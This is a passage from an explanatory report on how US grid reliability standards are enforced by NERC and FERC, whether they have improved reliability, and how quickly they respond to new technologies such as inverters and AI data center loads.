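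At the current maximum of $1,584,648 per violation per day, a single violation lasting 30 days could cost at most $47,539,440. Settlements are usually far smaller. Georgia Power agreed to pay SERC $175,000 for violating NERC's standards, according to RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6*, which is about 11% of the current maximum for one violation on one day.

The best-known penalty is much larger, a $25 million settlement that Florida Power and Light agreed to in October 2009 over a blackout in Florida in February 2008. The company paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and had to spend the other $5 million on improving reliability. FERC and NERC investigated the blackout together, and the case shows how FERC's own enforcement power can add to NERC's when a violation has visible consequences.

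In January 2019, NERC filed a $10 million settlement, then a record for cybersecurity, covering 127 violations of the CIP standards. The regional entities judged that the violations together posed a serious risk, yet the penalty averaged less than $79,000 per violation. NERC withheld the company's name, though news organizations identified it as Duke Energy. FERC normally expects NERC to publish enforcement cases but makes an exception where the details could endanger the grid's security. The exception is sensible, but it means the public may not learn which utilities have poor cybersecurity.

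The penalties are small for a large utility, and the legal maximum is a poor guide to what a company should expect to pay. This does not prove that enforcement is weak, since most violations are minor and the company also has to pay for the fix. Any deterrence probably comes as much from audits, publicity and the prospect of a case like Florida's as from the typical fine.

### A full case file for every violation

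In the early years, NERC had little room to treat small violations differently from large ones. FERC required a prompt report of every violation. When commenters on its 2006 rules suggested quarterly reports for less urgent violations, FERC replied that classifying violations by urgency was "ultimately subjective" and would send the wrong signal. Auditors checked companies against the same applicable standards regardless of their size or importance to the grid.

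The work increased in 2008, when FERC decided to review settlements in the same way as other penalties. It had planned to receive them for information only. Almost every case settled, so nearly all of them now needed a record that could withstand review. FERC let the first 37 penalties stand but asked for more detail in future: how many days each violation had lasted, how the facts related to each penalty factor, whether anyone had verified the fix, and whether several violations pointed to a wider failure.

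As a result, a minimal-risk violation with no fine could require a settlement agreement, a second document restating its terms, the original self-report or audit report, a mitigation plan, and proof that the company had completed it. Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone. By 2009 a large backlog had built up, and staff working through old cases had less time for current ones. Companies could wait a long time to learn the outcome.

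In October 2009, NERC asked FERC to accept 564 penalties against 140 companies in a single filing. Of these, 541 were for zero dollars. The other 23 ranged from $1,000 to $15,000 and totaled $91,000. FERC accepted them all and said the length of a case record should reflect the importance of the violation. It later suggested that NERC handle minor cases more like parking or speeding tickets.

NERC tried several shorter formats, including a spreadsheet citation that lasted only from January to August 2011. NERC could use it only for requirements with a lower or medium risk factor, which excluded many violations that had done no harm.

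The next attempt, "Find, Fix, Track and Report," lasted. NERC introduced it in September 2011 with a list of 117 cases. A company that had already corrected a minimal-risk violation faced no penalty, and NERC recorded the case in a few lines of a spreadsheet. FERC accepted the program in 2012 and extended it to some moderate-risk violations over the next two years. In 2015 it accepted an even simpler treatment, the compliance exception, along with self-logging and audits tailored to each company's risks.

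A violation can now go down one of four tracks.

| Track | Typical violation | Penalty | FERC's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk | None | Receives a record and checks a sample |
| Find, Fix, Track and Report | Minimal risk, or moderate risk in suitable cases | None | Receives a record and checks a sample |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Moderate risk | Possible | Has 30 days to review a short record |
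| Full notice of penalty | Serious risk, or a more complex case | Possible | Has 30 days to review a full record |

In the first half of 2025, moderate and serious violations made up less than 10% of the cases that NERC and the regional entities processed. Most of their work therefore concerns violations that pose little danger and bring no fine.

The simpler tracks did little to speed things up at first. The average age of a violation fell only from 11.86 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013, which FERC described as a marginal improvement. The backlog fell by nearly half in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026).

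### What FERC demanded in return

FERC allowed NERC to spend less effort on minor violations but insisted on being able to see all of them. When it accepted the Find, Fix, Track and Report program, it required clear criteria for which cases qualified, public posting, verified fixes and consistent treatment across regions. In 2013 it refused to drop a rule that a senior officer must attest that the company has fixed the violation. Before a company may log its own minor violations, the regional entity must formally review the company's internal controls, the checks it uses to prevent and catch mistakes. If a company repeats a violation, the regional entity must reconsider whether the company still deserves the lightest treatment.

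NERC has repeatedly asked for more freedom in how it handles violations. In 2014 it proposed keeping compliance exceptions out of public view, arguing that publishing "trivial instances of noncompliance" had no benefit and used up resources. FERC disagreed, saying that publication educates the industry and helps outsiders oversee NERC. In 2017 FERC rejected a narrower proposal to end public posting only for self-logged violations. It also refused to let NERC treat some moderate-risk violations as compliance exceptions.

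NERC made its most ambitious request in 2021. It asked FERC to end the minimum audit interval for the organizations that run the grid in real time, calling fixed intervals "arbitrary", and to replace monthly submissions of compliance exceptions with periodic samples. FERC rejected both ideas in 2022. It said some of the changes would remove much of NERC's enforcement from FERC's review, and that the law's supporting regulations called for rigorous audits and prompt reporting of violations.

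NERC reasonably argued that its staff should spend their time on the most dangerous violations. But if FERC saw only a sample, it could less easily tell whether a regional entity was labeling serious violations as minor. The regional entities judge how serious a violation is, and that judgment determines how closely anyone else will look at the case.

FERC and NERC staff already check this labeling by jointly reviewing a sample of minor cases each year. Their 2025 review found no issues, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025). This is some reassurance, though NERC was helping to review a program it is responsible for. NERC's supervision of the regional entities has also had gaps. In 2021, FERC found that NERC had not completed its required audits of them, and objected to the alternative NERC proposed.

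FERC's staff also audit some companies directly. In fiscal year 2025, these audits found that most of the companies' cybersecurity procedures met the CIP standards, but also found some potential violations and security risks, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

### Do audits reward paperwork?

Critics have long said that enforcement makes companies concentrate on records at the expense of the grid. Even inside NERC, a planning committee's 2011 draft paper made 18 recommendations meant to let companies focus more on reliability and less on administration.

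The complaint has some force because auditors mostly see evidence of work rather than the work itself. A company that tested every relay but lost the records may fail an audit, while one with complete records of a badly designed procedure may pass. Assembling the evidence also often takes engineers away from maintaining equipment.

FERC replies that an auditor cannot confirm compliance without documents, and that keeping them may also help a company focus on meeting the standard. A stronger reason to require records is that large blackouts are rare, so a regulator that judged companies only by results would usually discover bad practices too late. An auditor with a clearance rule and inspection records could have spotted FirstEnergy's overgrown trees before the August 2003 blackout.

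Some errors that look like paperwork problems can also affect the physical grid. A facility rating is the most power that a line or transformer can safely carry. Operators use ratings to decide how much power to send, so a wrong number in a database can lead them to overload equipment without realizing it. NERC reports that violations of the facility ratings standard have been among the three most common in operations and planning for five years. In the first half of 2025, they also accounted for the most moderate-risk cases in that category.

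Some standards are violated often mainly because they govern repetitive work, so the raw number of violations is a poor measure of danger. In 2025, five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 reported violations, while the most-reported operations and planning standard accounted for 89. NERC points out that the most-reported CIP standards cover tasks that companies perform very often. One covers software security patches, and a company that installs thousands of them has thousands of chances to miss a deadline.

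NERC has also begun to record why violations happen. It attributed more than 40% of the first 1,800 cases it classified this way to weak preventive controls or to missing or inadequate policies and procedures. This gives some support to auditors who ask to see procedures. But many standards require a written procedure, so a missing document can be both the violation and its recorded cause. The figures also do not show that better procedures prevent blackouts.

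Fear of penalties can also slow the writing of new rules, because companies may resist a draft they otherwise support. In late 2024, NERC said it would introduce an "abeyance period" after some new standards take effect, so companies could discuss early problems without fear of being found in violation.

The dispute over paperwork is hard to settle without evidence that enforcement improves reliability, which FERC has sought for years. In 2014 it wrote that it was "difficult to gauge the direct benefit" of Find, Fix, Track and Report to grid reliability. The next year it ordered NERC to develop measures of success, such as whether companies were finding and fixing minor violations faster. In 2024 it again told NERC to produce comprehensive performance measures, and NERC submitted its proposals in June 2025.

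## Did mandatory standards make the grid more reliable?

Evidence that mandatory standards improved reliability could take three forms:

- fewer cascading outages since June 18, 2007, when the first standards became enforceable
- fewer outages from the specific causes that a standard addresses, such as overgrown trees
- fewer outages than the grid would have had if the rules had stayed voluntary

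Only the third would settle the matter, and it is the hardest to obtain, partly because very large blackouts are rare. The northeastern blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were 38 years apart. Suppose blackouts of that size happen at random, once every 30 years on average. The chance of going 19 years without one would be 53% if the standards did nothing and 73% if they halved the risk. The absence of another blackout like the one in 2003 is therefore only weak evidence that the standards work.

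Researchers can't compare utilities under binding rules with similar utilities under voluntary ones, because the standards took effect across the continental United States at the same time. They can compare the years before and after 2007, but any difference would also reflect everything else that changed. Utilities began using laser scanning to find overgrown trees, and solar farms, wind farms and batteries spread across the grid. The 2003 blackout had also given every utility a reason to be more careful, even without a new law.

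Smaller failures happen often enough to count, so they make a better test.

### Tree contacts

Trees touching power lines were a major factor in two western blackouts in 1996 and in the 2003 blackout, according to FERC (2013). The first mandatory vegetation standard covered lines at 200 kV and above. It required each owner to write a trimming program with minimum clearances but let owners choose how often to inspect their lines.

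FERC approved a stricter version in 2013, in an order that appears in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2013). It requires the owner of a line to:

- keep plants outside a minimum distance, within which current could jump from the wire to a branch, allowing for the way wires sag and sway
- inspect every covered line at least once a year
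- complete all the work in its annual trimming plan
- alert the control center without delay if a plant could cause a fault at any moment
- take other precautions, such as reducing the load on the line, if something prevents the trimming

A branch inside the minimum distance is a violation even if it never causes an outage. Owners are not responsible when the cause is a natural disaster or certain other events outside their control. The 2013 version also covers some lines below 200 kV whose loss could start a cascade. All three lines that hit trees in Ohio in 2003 ran at 345 kV, so even the first version would have applied to them.

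NERC's *Vegetation-Related Transmission Outage Report Third Quarter 2009* (2009) includes counts of outages caused by vegetation growing into lines of 230 kV or more, from both before and after the rule became mandatory.

| January to September | Outages |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 7 |
| 2005 | 15 |
| 2006 | 9 |
| 2007 | 15 |
| 2008 | 11 |
| 2009 | 3 |

There was no immediate improvement. Eleven of the vegetation-related outages in 2007 came between July and September, the first full quarter under the mandatory rule. The same quarter had five in 2008, according to NERC's *Third Quarter 2008 Vegetation-Related Transmission Outages* (2008), and none in 2009. Most contacts between vegetation and power lines happen in those months, after the spring growth.

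These vegetation-related outages averaged 11.4 a year from 2004 to 2008. If they occur independently at that rate, the chance of three or fewer in a given year is about 0.4%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the drop in 2009. A delay of a year or two after the standards became mandatory also makes sense, because companies needed time to clear years of overgrowth and regional entities needed time to bring cases. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describes one early case, in which Alabama Power paid $50,000 after kudzu, a fast-growing vine, caused a short outage in July 2007. Still, 2009 is a single year, and we can't tell from these figures whether the drop came from the threat of penalties, better trimming methods, or favorable weather.

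Outages caused by trees falling from outside the strip of land a utility controls offer a rough comparison, because NERC does not treat them as violations, as it does when a tree grows into a line or falls on it from inside the strip. NERC counted 15 of these outages in the first nine months of 2009, and *Enforcement Explained* (Reisinger, 2025) gives an average of about 28 a year from 2020 to 2025. They have therefore not disappeared, though storms affect them heavily and the standard now covers more lines.

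Reisinger, a lawyer at the regional entity ReliabilityFirst, also reports that NERC and the regional entities settled only eight violations of the main clearance duty between January 2020 and August 2025. The number of tree contacts may differ, because some violations never reach a settlement and a branch can break the rule without touching a wire. Still, so few settled violations would be unlikely if grow-in outages had returned to a dozen or so a year.

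The remaining violations can still be dangerous. About 58% of the vegetation violations settled in this period posed a serious risk to the grid, and the average penalty exceeded $200,000, the highest for any standard outside cyber and physical security. Some companies had inspected their lines when the trees were bare. Others had left nearly all the work to contractors without supervising them.

By 2013 FERC was crediting the industry with "important strides" against tree contacts. The vegetation standard probably contributed, given the timing and the contrast with falling trees, although nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it. The standard is also unusually easy to apply because engineers knew the cause of the problem, an inspector can measure the gap between a branch and a wire, and the owner can cut the branch back.

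### Better wires, less dependable power plants

The wider trends are mixed. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that transmission outages are becoming shorter and less severe. After Hurricane Helene caused a record number of transmission outages in 2024, the high-voltage grid recovered in half the average time for earlier hurricanes of similar strength.

Conventional power plants have become less dependable. Their forced outage rate, the share of their capacity unavailable because of unplanned failures, rose to 9.2% in 2025 from its usual range of 7% to 8%, according to a summary of NERC's 2026 report by the American Public Power Association (2026), a trade group for publicly owned utilities. Coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants, which use waste heat to generate extra power, accounted for most of the increase. Age may explain some of the increase, since most large coal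 units are more than 40 years old (Utility Dive, 2026). NERC cannot require owners to replace these units.

Large electricity customers have also started causing problems. Twice in 2025, data centers suddenly cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts (MW), and many smaller drops exceeded 100 MW. The standards for such customers came too late to affect these figures.

Klass, Macey and colleagues (2024) report a much bleaker trend in *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability*. "Major disruptions" on the US grid rose from fewer than two dozen in 2000 to more than 180 in 2020. They blame the way the grid is governed, including the industry's influence over NERC. But this count is a poor test of NERC's standards because it combines failures of the high-voltage system with storm damage to local lines, which the standards do not cover. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, ice and falling trees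 damaged local lines and cut off about one million people, but grid operators did not have to disconnect anyone to balance supply and demand.

### Two cascades under binding rules

The Florida blackout of February 26, 2008 happened eight months after the standards took effect. To find out why a switch had failed at a substation near Miami, an engineer at Florida Power and Light disabled the main relay protection and its local backup at the same time. When the equipment short-circuited, no relay at the substation could isolate it promptly. The disturbance spread, and the system lost 22 transmission lines, about 4,300 MW of generation and 3,650 MW of customer demand.

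The standards already covered much of what had gone wrong. FERC and NERC alleged that the company had violated them, and the company agreed to the $25 million settlement without admitting any violations. The threat of a penalty had not stopped one employee from removing two layers of protection at once, but the cascade stayed within Florida.

The blackout of September 8, 2011 is harder to excuse. A technician at Arizona Public Service missed a step while switching equipment at a substation, and a 500 kV line in Arizona tripped. The line was part of a route that carries power to southern California. Its power shifted to other lines and transformers, which then overloaded, and the San Diego area lost power within 11 minutes. The outage affected about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and northern Mexico, some for up to 12 hours.

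Under the N-1 criterion, the grid should have survived the loss of that line. The joint FERC and NERC inquiry found that operators had not been running the system securely enough for that. They had planned the day's operations with incomplete information about their neighbors' networks and could not see enough of those networks in real time. The Ohio operators had similar problems in 2003, but by 2011 the N-1 criterion had been binding for four years.

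The inquiry also exposed a weakness in how the rules defined the grid. Some of the equipment that overloaded supplied a 92 kV network, below the 100 kV level at which NERC's standards generally start to apply. Planners and operators had paid too little attention to how this network could affect higher-voltage lines.

FERC and NERC reached settlements with several organizations. One, valued at $16 million, involved WECC, the regional entity that enforced NERC's standards in the West. At the time of the blackout, WECC was also the region's reliability coordinator, so it was responsible for both overseeing the grid and enforcing the rules on its operators. It later moved the coordinator role to a separate company.

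These two events show that mandatory standards did not end cascading outages. Cascades may have become less frequent or less extensive, but two cases are too few to establish that.

### Texas in 2021: a shortage and a near-collapse

Two different things went wrong in Texas in February 2021, and only one of them became a disaster.

The first was a shortage of power. Extreme cold froze equipment at power plants and disrupted the supply of natural gas, just as people needed more electricity for heating. In Texas and the south-central states, 61,305 MW of generation was unavailable, according to NERC. The Texas grid operator ordered utilities to cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand, and restoring everyone's power took days. More than 4.5 million people lost power and more than 200 died.

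In their final report, FERC and NERC faulted both electric and gas companies for failing to prepare for the cold, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Release Final Texas Storm Report*. NERC had published voluntary advice on winter preparation, but no national standard required power plants to protect their equipment against freezing, which might have helped. Even a strong standard would not have applied to gas wells and pipelines, because section 215 does not cover them. Klass and colleagues point out that no agency is responsible for making sure pipelines deliver gas reliably to power plants.

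The second problem was that the entire Texas grid nearly collapsed early on February 15. Generators on the same grid normally turn in step to produce current at 60 hertz (cycles per second). When demand exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency falls. In Texas it stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes at that level, more generators could have disconnected to prevent damage. That would have lowered the frequency further and might have shut down the whole grid, which could have taken weeks to restart.

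The operators prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off more customers until the frequency recovered. The frequency bottomed out at 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 hertz at which automatic load shedding would have started. NERC's standards require operators to have plans and authority for shedding load in an emergency. The Ohio operators had the same authority in 2003 but did not use it.

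The near-collapse is therefore modest evidence for the standards, because emergency procedures contained a failure that the rules on preparing power plants had done nothing to prevent. But the Texas operator had its own strong reasons to save its grid, and earlier operators had shed load successfully under voluntary rules.

### Winter storms since Texas

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott caused an even larger loss of generation. At the worst point, 90,500 MW was unexpectedly unavailable across the eastern grid, and operators in the Southeast cut off 5,400 MW of demand, according to Power Magazine (2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, imposed its first rolling blackouts. Goggin (2026), an energy consultant, testified to Congress that gas plants accounted for 63% of the unplanned outages, compared with 55% in the 2021 storm.

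FERC had approved the first cold weather standards before Winter Storm Elliott, but companies did not have to comply until April 2023. Elliott is therefore an example of the harm that can occur when a standard takes effect too late, but it is not evidence of how well the standard would have worked. Later winters provide some evidence on that.

| Event | Generation unexpectedly unavailable | Demand that operators cut off |
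|---|---|---|
| February 2021, Texas and south-central states | 61,305 MW | About 20,000 MW in Texas alone |
| December 2022, eastern grid | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW in the Southeast |
| January 2025, eastern and Texas grids | 71,022 MW | None |
| January and February 2026, mainly the Midwest, South and Northeast | Similar to January 2025 | None |

Customer outages depend on more than how much generation fails. More generation failed in January 2025 than in the 2021 storm, but the failures were spread across two grids. In 2021, Texas lost much of its own supply and could import little.

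FERC and NERC found in September 2026 that generators had performed better in the latest storms than in those before 2025. They listed the cold weather standards among the reasons, along with lessons from earlier storms, the startup of power plants before the cold arrived, and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy that made more generation available. They did not estimate how much each had helped.

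NERC's president, however, told Congress that the 2026 storm was a "near-miss" (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). Operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level, and the Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders. The weather was also warmer than first forecast, and school and business closures reduced demand. The same preparations might not have been enough for a longer or colder storm.

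The January 2025 review found improvements since the 2021 and 2022 storms, but those storms were exceptionally bad, so later winters would probably have looked better even without new rules. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) compared the winter of 2024–2025 with a longer record and found that generator outages were "consistent with historical performance". This longer comparison gives little sign that the new standards had changed ordinary winter performance.

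None of the major failures since 2007 clearly happened while companies were following adequate, enforceable standards. In Florida and southern California, investigators found conduct that the rules already prohibited. There was no binding rule on freezing power plants when the Texas grid failed, and one had still not taken effect by the failures of December 2022. Investigators look for a broken or missing rule after every blackout and can nearly always find one, so it would be partly circular to take this record as evidence that the standards work when companies follow them.

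First and Faugust, who generally defend the regime, write that its future reforms will depend on whether NERC can demonstrate concrete improvements in reliability. So far, NERC has come closest to doing so with the vegetation standard. The record on cascading outages since 2007 is consistent with the regime having reduced the danger, but also with luck.

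## How quickly can the grid's rule-makers respond to new technology?

The standard on trees dealt with a hazard that engineers had understood for decades. NERC has less time to respond to new equipment, which can spread across the grid before anyone has written a rule for it.

NERC was slow at first even with familiar problems. It forecast that standards would take 12 to 15 months to develop, but they took 21.7 months on average. Three years after Order No. 693, it had responded to only about 15% of the order's directives. Years can also pass between the first warning and the start of drafting, and development time doesn't include that wait.

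### Inverters: nearly nine years

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which devices called inverters convert into the alternating current the grid uses. Most modern wind turbines also have inverters. An inverter's software can disconnect a plant or pause its output within a fraction of a second of detecting unusual voltage or frequency. Engineers call the ability to keep running through a brief disturbance "ride-through".

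In August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on transmission lines, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped, partly because some inverters misread the grid's frequency. Similar events followed, and for several years NERC relied largely on voluntary guidance. In November 2022, FERC told NERC to register more plants that use inverters by May 2026. In October 2023, FERC ordered new standards in Order No. 901. It divided the work into three batches because there was so much of it, with deadlines in November 2024, 2025 and 2026 (FERC, 2026).

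The ride-through standard was in the first batch, but it did not get enough votes from the industry to pass. In 2024 NERC's board used section 321, which lets it overrule a ballot to meet a FERC directive, to finish the standard. The board had not used that power in more than a decade, according to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025). FERC approved the standard in July 2025, almost nine years after the fire.

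The second batch went more smoothly. NERC's board adopted it on October 31, 2025, as the American Public Power Association reported, and NERC filed it four days later. FERC approved it in February 2026, according to Texas RE, the regional entity for Texas. The last batch was still being drafted that August.

A much smaller change, a new reporting rule, took more than five years. In November 2020, NERC published a report on one of the solar failures in California. A follow-up analysis found that companies did not have to report such events, because the reporting thresholds suited large conventional power plants. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), work on the new rule began in May 2023, the first draft won only 32% support that September, the second won 91% in January 2026, and the rule went to NERC's board in June.

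The rule did not require anyone to install new equipment to gather data. Comment and voting periods took less than five months of the five and a half years. Most of the delay came before the project began or between drafts.

### Cold weather: nearly twelve years

In February 2011, extreme cold shut down power plants in Texas and the Southwest. That August, FERC and NERC staff recommended that plant owners prepare their equipment for winter. NERC turned the recommendation into voluntary advice. After another cold spell in January 2018, staff recommended a mandatory standard, and in 2019 NERC started a project to draft one.

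NERC filed the first cold weather standards in June 2021, four months after the Texas disaster, and FERC approved them that August. Work on the standards had begun before the disaster, which probably added urgency. Companies had to comply from April 2023, nearly twelve years after the original recommendations, and for about eight of those years nobody was drafting a binding rule.

The inquiry into the Texas outages led to more standards. FERC approved two of them, on emergency operations and daily planning, on February 15, 2024, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*. NERC's board sent FERC a stricter standard for generators without ballot approval, using section 321 for the second time in 2024.

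### Data centers that suddenly stop drawing power

Large data centers have batteries and generators to protect their computers from power problems. If the grid's voltage dips or spikes, automatic controls can switch a data center to its own supply within moments. Demand on the grid then drops sharply without warning, leaving too much generation. Frequency and voltage can rise, which may cause other equipment to disconnect.

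In 2024 a transmission failure in Virginia caused dozens of data centers to switch to backup power at once, cutting demand by about 1,500 MW (Behr, 2026, *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*). The grid kept operating, but NERC warned that the same event among a cluster of much larger data centers could cause cascading outages.

A larger loss of demand came on July 22, 2026, after a routine fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia. Demand across PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM balanced supply and demand again in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC's standard allows, and its review found no significant effect on reliability, according to AMPYX CYBER. By November, however, PJM (2026) was describing the scale and speed of such events as a serious threat. Although the operators coped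 in July, the loss was about two and a half times the one in 2024, and PJM expects up to 30,000 MW of additional large computing loads by 2030.

AI training can also cause rapid swings in demand, because thousands of chips work at the same time and then pause while the system combines their results. Demand at a large site may fall by 300 MW in moments and rise again just as quickly. Behr quotes an engineer at a nonprofit grid research group who warns that the resulting oscillations could damage the turbine shafts of nearby power plants. The chipmaker NVIDIA says its newer systems smooth out these swings.

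NERC has analyzed unexpected losses of computing load since 2022. Its formal response then went through these steps:

- August 2024: NERC's technical committee set up a task force on large loads.
- February 2025: NERC's board told staff to prepare an action plan.
- September 2025: NERC issued an alert with recommendations to the industry.
- March 2026: A NERC working group found the existing standards inadequate, and a drafting project began.
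- May 4, 2026: NERC issued a "Level 3" alert, a rare step, listing seven essential actions.
- July 16, 2026: FERC ordered NERC to file standards by December 31.
- August 19, 2026: NERC published draft standards and revised registry criteria.
- Mid-October 2026: The standards passed their final ballot, as Walton reported.
- November 2026: NERC filed its proposal with FERC, according to Patel.

The May alert was by far the quickest measure. NERC's board approved it on April 16, and NERC issued it 18 days later. Companies had to acknowledge it within a week and report on their progress by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). But NERC could only urge them to carry out the alert's seven actions. The alert went to utilities and grid operators because the data centers were not yet on NERC's registry.

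### What would the new rules require?

The thresholds for registering a computing site, 50 MW and 100 kV, are higher than the 20 MW and 60 kV NERC first proposed in April, which were close to those for solar, wind and battery plants. NERC (2026) reports that it revised the criteria after public comments. The change spares smaller sites the cost of compliance, but it could leave out clusters of small sites that disconnect together, as NERC's registry once left out solar plants.

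*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation from the Texas grid operator, outlines the three new standards in the August drafts.

| Standard | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| CLO-001: connection and modeling | Planners study each new site before it connects. Owners describe how their equipment reacts to disturbances and what the computers will be used for, with updates at least every 13 months. |
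| CLO-002: daily operation | Sites give grid operators the data they request, keep a working communication link and follow operating instructions. |
| CLO-003: monitoring and protection | Companies install devices that record electrical disturbances. Owners set up a process for choosing the settings of their protective equipment. |

These rules govern how AI data centers use electricity, not what AI systems decide or do. An owner would have to tell planners how it expects the computers to be used, but only so that the planners can predict the site's power demand.

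The drafts also do not require a data center to ride through a voltage dip. NERC left that for a second phase, along with cybersecurity, checks of the owners' models against real disturbances, and several other matters. The first standards should help engineers predict and investigate a sudden loss of load, but they would do less to prevent one.

NERC must send FERC a plan for the second phase by March 1, 2027. Meier reports that both FERC and NERC's board want ride-through rules as soon as possible, and that work on the new standards will continue into 2027.

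Regional authorities have moved faster on this point. On November 16, 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for large computing loads in its region, starting January 16, 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had already been following them. Texas regulators had adopted their own rules for data centers on July 9 to avoid cascading outages, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026).

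### Why was the third case faster?

| Problem | First warning | First main standards reached FERC | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverters | August 2016 | November 2024 | 8 years, 3 months |
| Cold weather | August 2011 | June 2021 | 9 years, 10 months |
| Computing loads | 2022 | November 2026 | About 4 years |

The computing-load standards took about 27 months from the creation of the task force and only eight from the start of drafting. But comparing them with the inverter standards overstates their speed, because the inverter standards that reached FERC in 2024 also covered ride-through. FERC had not approved the computing-load standards by early December 2026, so they were not yet enforceable.

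A firm deadline probably helped, although NERC had chosen the end of 2026 as its target before FERC intervened. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) made that date binding because FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The binding deadline also allowed NERC's board to use section 321 if the industry voted no.

Other recent projects fit this pattern. In June 2025, FERC ordered NERC to extend a cybersecurity standard on monitoring internal networks and gave it until September 2026. The first draft won 84% support, and the standard reached NERC's board within a year. In December 2022, by contrast, FERC told NERC to evaluate the physical security standard but did not order a specific change. The first draft of a revision won less than 12% support in 2024, and NERC needed three more drafts before support passed two-thirds.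 The cybersecurity change was also simpler, so the deadline cannot explain the whole difference.

Deadlines do not guarantee agreement either. FERC had set one for the inverter ride-through standard, and the industry still voted it down.

NERC also shortened the procedure for computing loads. NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists a 30-day comment period for the first drafts, while the reporting, cybersecurity and physical security drafts had 45 days. NERC worked on the registry criteria and the standards at the same time, and set up a temporary advisory group that included the kinds of companies the rules would cover. In August, NERC's president, Jim Robb, wrote to industry chief executives, asking them to review their companies' positions personally and stressing the urgency of passing the standards on the first ballot.

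The narrow scope may have mattered most. The drafting team reused language from existing standards wherever it could and left out technical details that were still changing. It saved time partly by concentrating on procedures and information and postponing limits on how equipment must perform, which are the hardest part to agree on.

The voters' interests may have helped too. Utilities have many votes in NERC's ballots, but many of the new duties would fall on data centers, and companies may agree faster on rules that apply to others. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, had urged NERC to hold data centers to standards like those for generators. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had declined to say whether it supported mandatory standards, and asked NERC to base any requirements on complete evidence and on what the equipment can do.

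### Could this process keep up with AI?

Anthropic released new versions of Claude Opus, then its most capable AI model, in May, August and November 2025. At that pace, two or three new versions would appear in the eight months it took to draft, approve and file the computing-load standards, and about nine in the 27 months since NERC set up its task force.

This would be a serious problem for a standard that depended on the abilities of a particular AI model. A test designed for one version might be too easy or irrelevant by the time companies had to use it. A rule about results can last longer. The vegetation standard sets a distance between a branch and a wire, which applies whatever tools a utility uses to trim trees. Similarly, a requirement that a data center stay connected during a specified voltage dip does not depend on which AI model it is running.

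Durable wording does not help until someone starts writing the rule. Much of the delay in the cold weather case and in the reporting rule for solar failures came before drafting began. An AI regulator that waited for several similar accidents before starting work could fall far behind even if it wrote rules quickly.

### NERC tries to speed up

NERC had already tried to speed up its process in 2023. It let drafting teams skip the final ballot if a draft had at least 85% support, allowed shorter comment periods on later drafts, and gave its board the power to order a new standard on its own initiative. It also dropped its requirement to stay accredited by ANSI, the private standards body. NERC later found that these changes had saved only a modest amount of time. One change was meant to send more technically reviewed project requests through a quicker comment procedure, but more of them ended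 up going through the longer one.

Membership of the body that votes on NERC standards shrank by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and four of its ten segments had never had enough voters for their votes to carry full weight. Some companies told NERC that they could no longer keep up with all the drafts.

The reforms that NERC's board accepted in February 2026 go further. They would change how NERC drafts standards and holds ballots, and would combine large and small customers into one voting segment and generators and power marketers into another. A subcommittee would replace the Standards Committee and could pause or end a project at any stage. NERC plans to present the rule changes to its board in spring 2027.

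In NERC's 2025 industry survey, few respondents opposed the reform's aims, but some worried about its breadth and the burden of carrying it out. Shockley has a more specific concern, that engineers would have fewer chances to correct a draft prepared by NERC's staff and AI tools. Some people also worry about losing an outside check. In Energy Central's *Standard Processes Manual Revisions to Address SPSEG Recommendations*, an industry participant asked why NERC would leave an ANSI process that had worked well for decades. That objection was to the 2023 changes, and NERC kept most of the ANSI voting framework, but the new plans raise a similar issue. Under the draft rules, for example, a company disputing which segment it may vote in would appeal directly to NERC's chief executive. Such appeals now go to a committee of industry representatives and then to NERC's board.

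The computing-load standards went from first draft to final ballot in two months under the existing voting rules, so NERC can move quickly without these reforms when the scope is narrow and a deadline is close. The reforms could help more with ordinary projects, which often stall after a failed vote or wait years to start. They would not shorten FERC's review or the time companies get to comply after FERC approves a standard. For the 2026 standard on coordinated cyberattacks, companies get about three years.

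## How does the grid approve automatic action, and could an AI system pass?

NERC can take years to write a rule for new equipment, but it already has a standard for approving automatic controls called remedial action schemes. These schemes trip generators, shed load or reconfigure the grid when they detect conditions that engineers set in advance. The owner must get the whole scheme approved before switching it on, but no operator approves each action.

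Suppose a 900 MW power plant supplies a city over two lines, each able to carry 600 MW. If one line trips, the other must carry all 900 MW and will soon overload. A remedial action scheme can monitor both lines and cut the plant's output by 300 MW as soon as either one trips, faster than an operator could react. With the scheme in place, the owner can run the plant at full output without building a third line.

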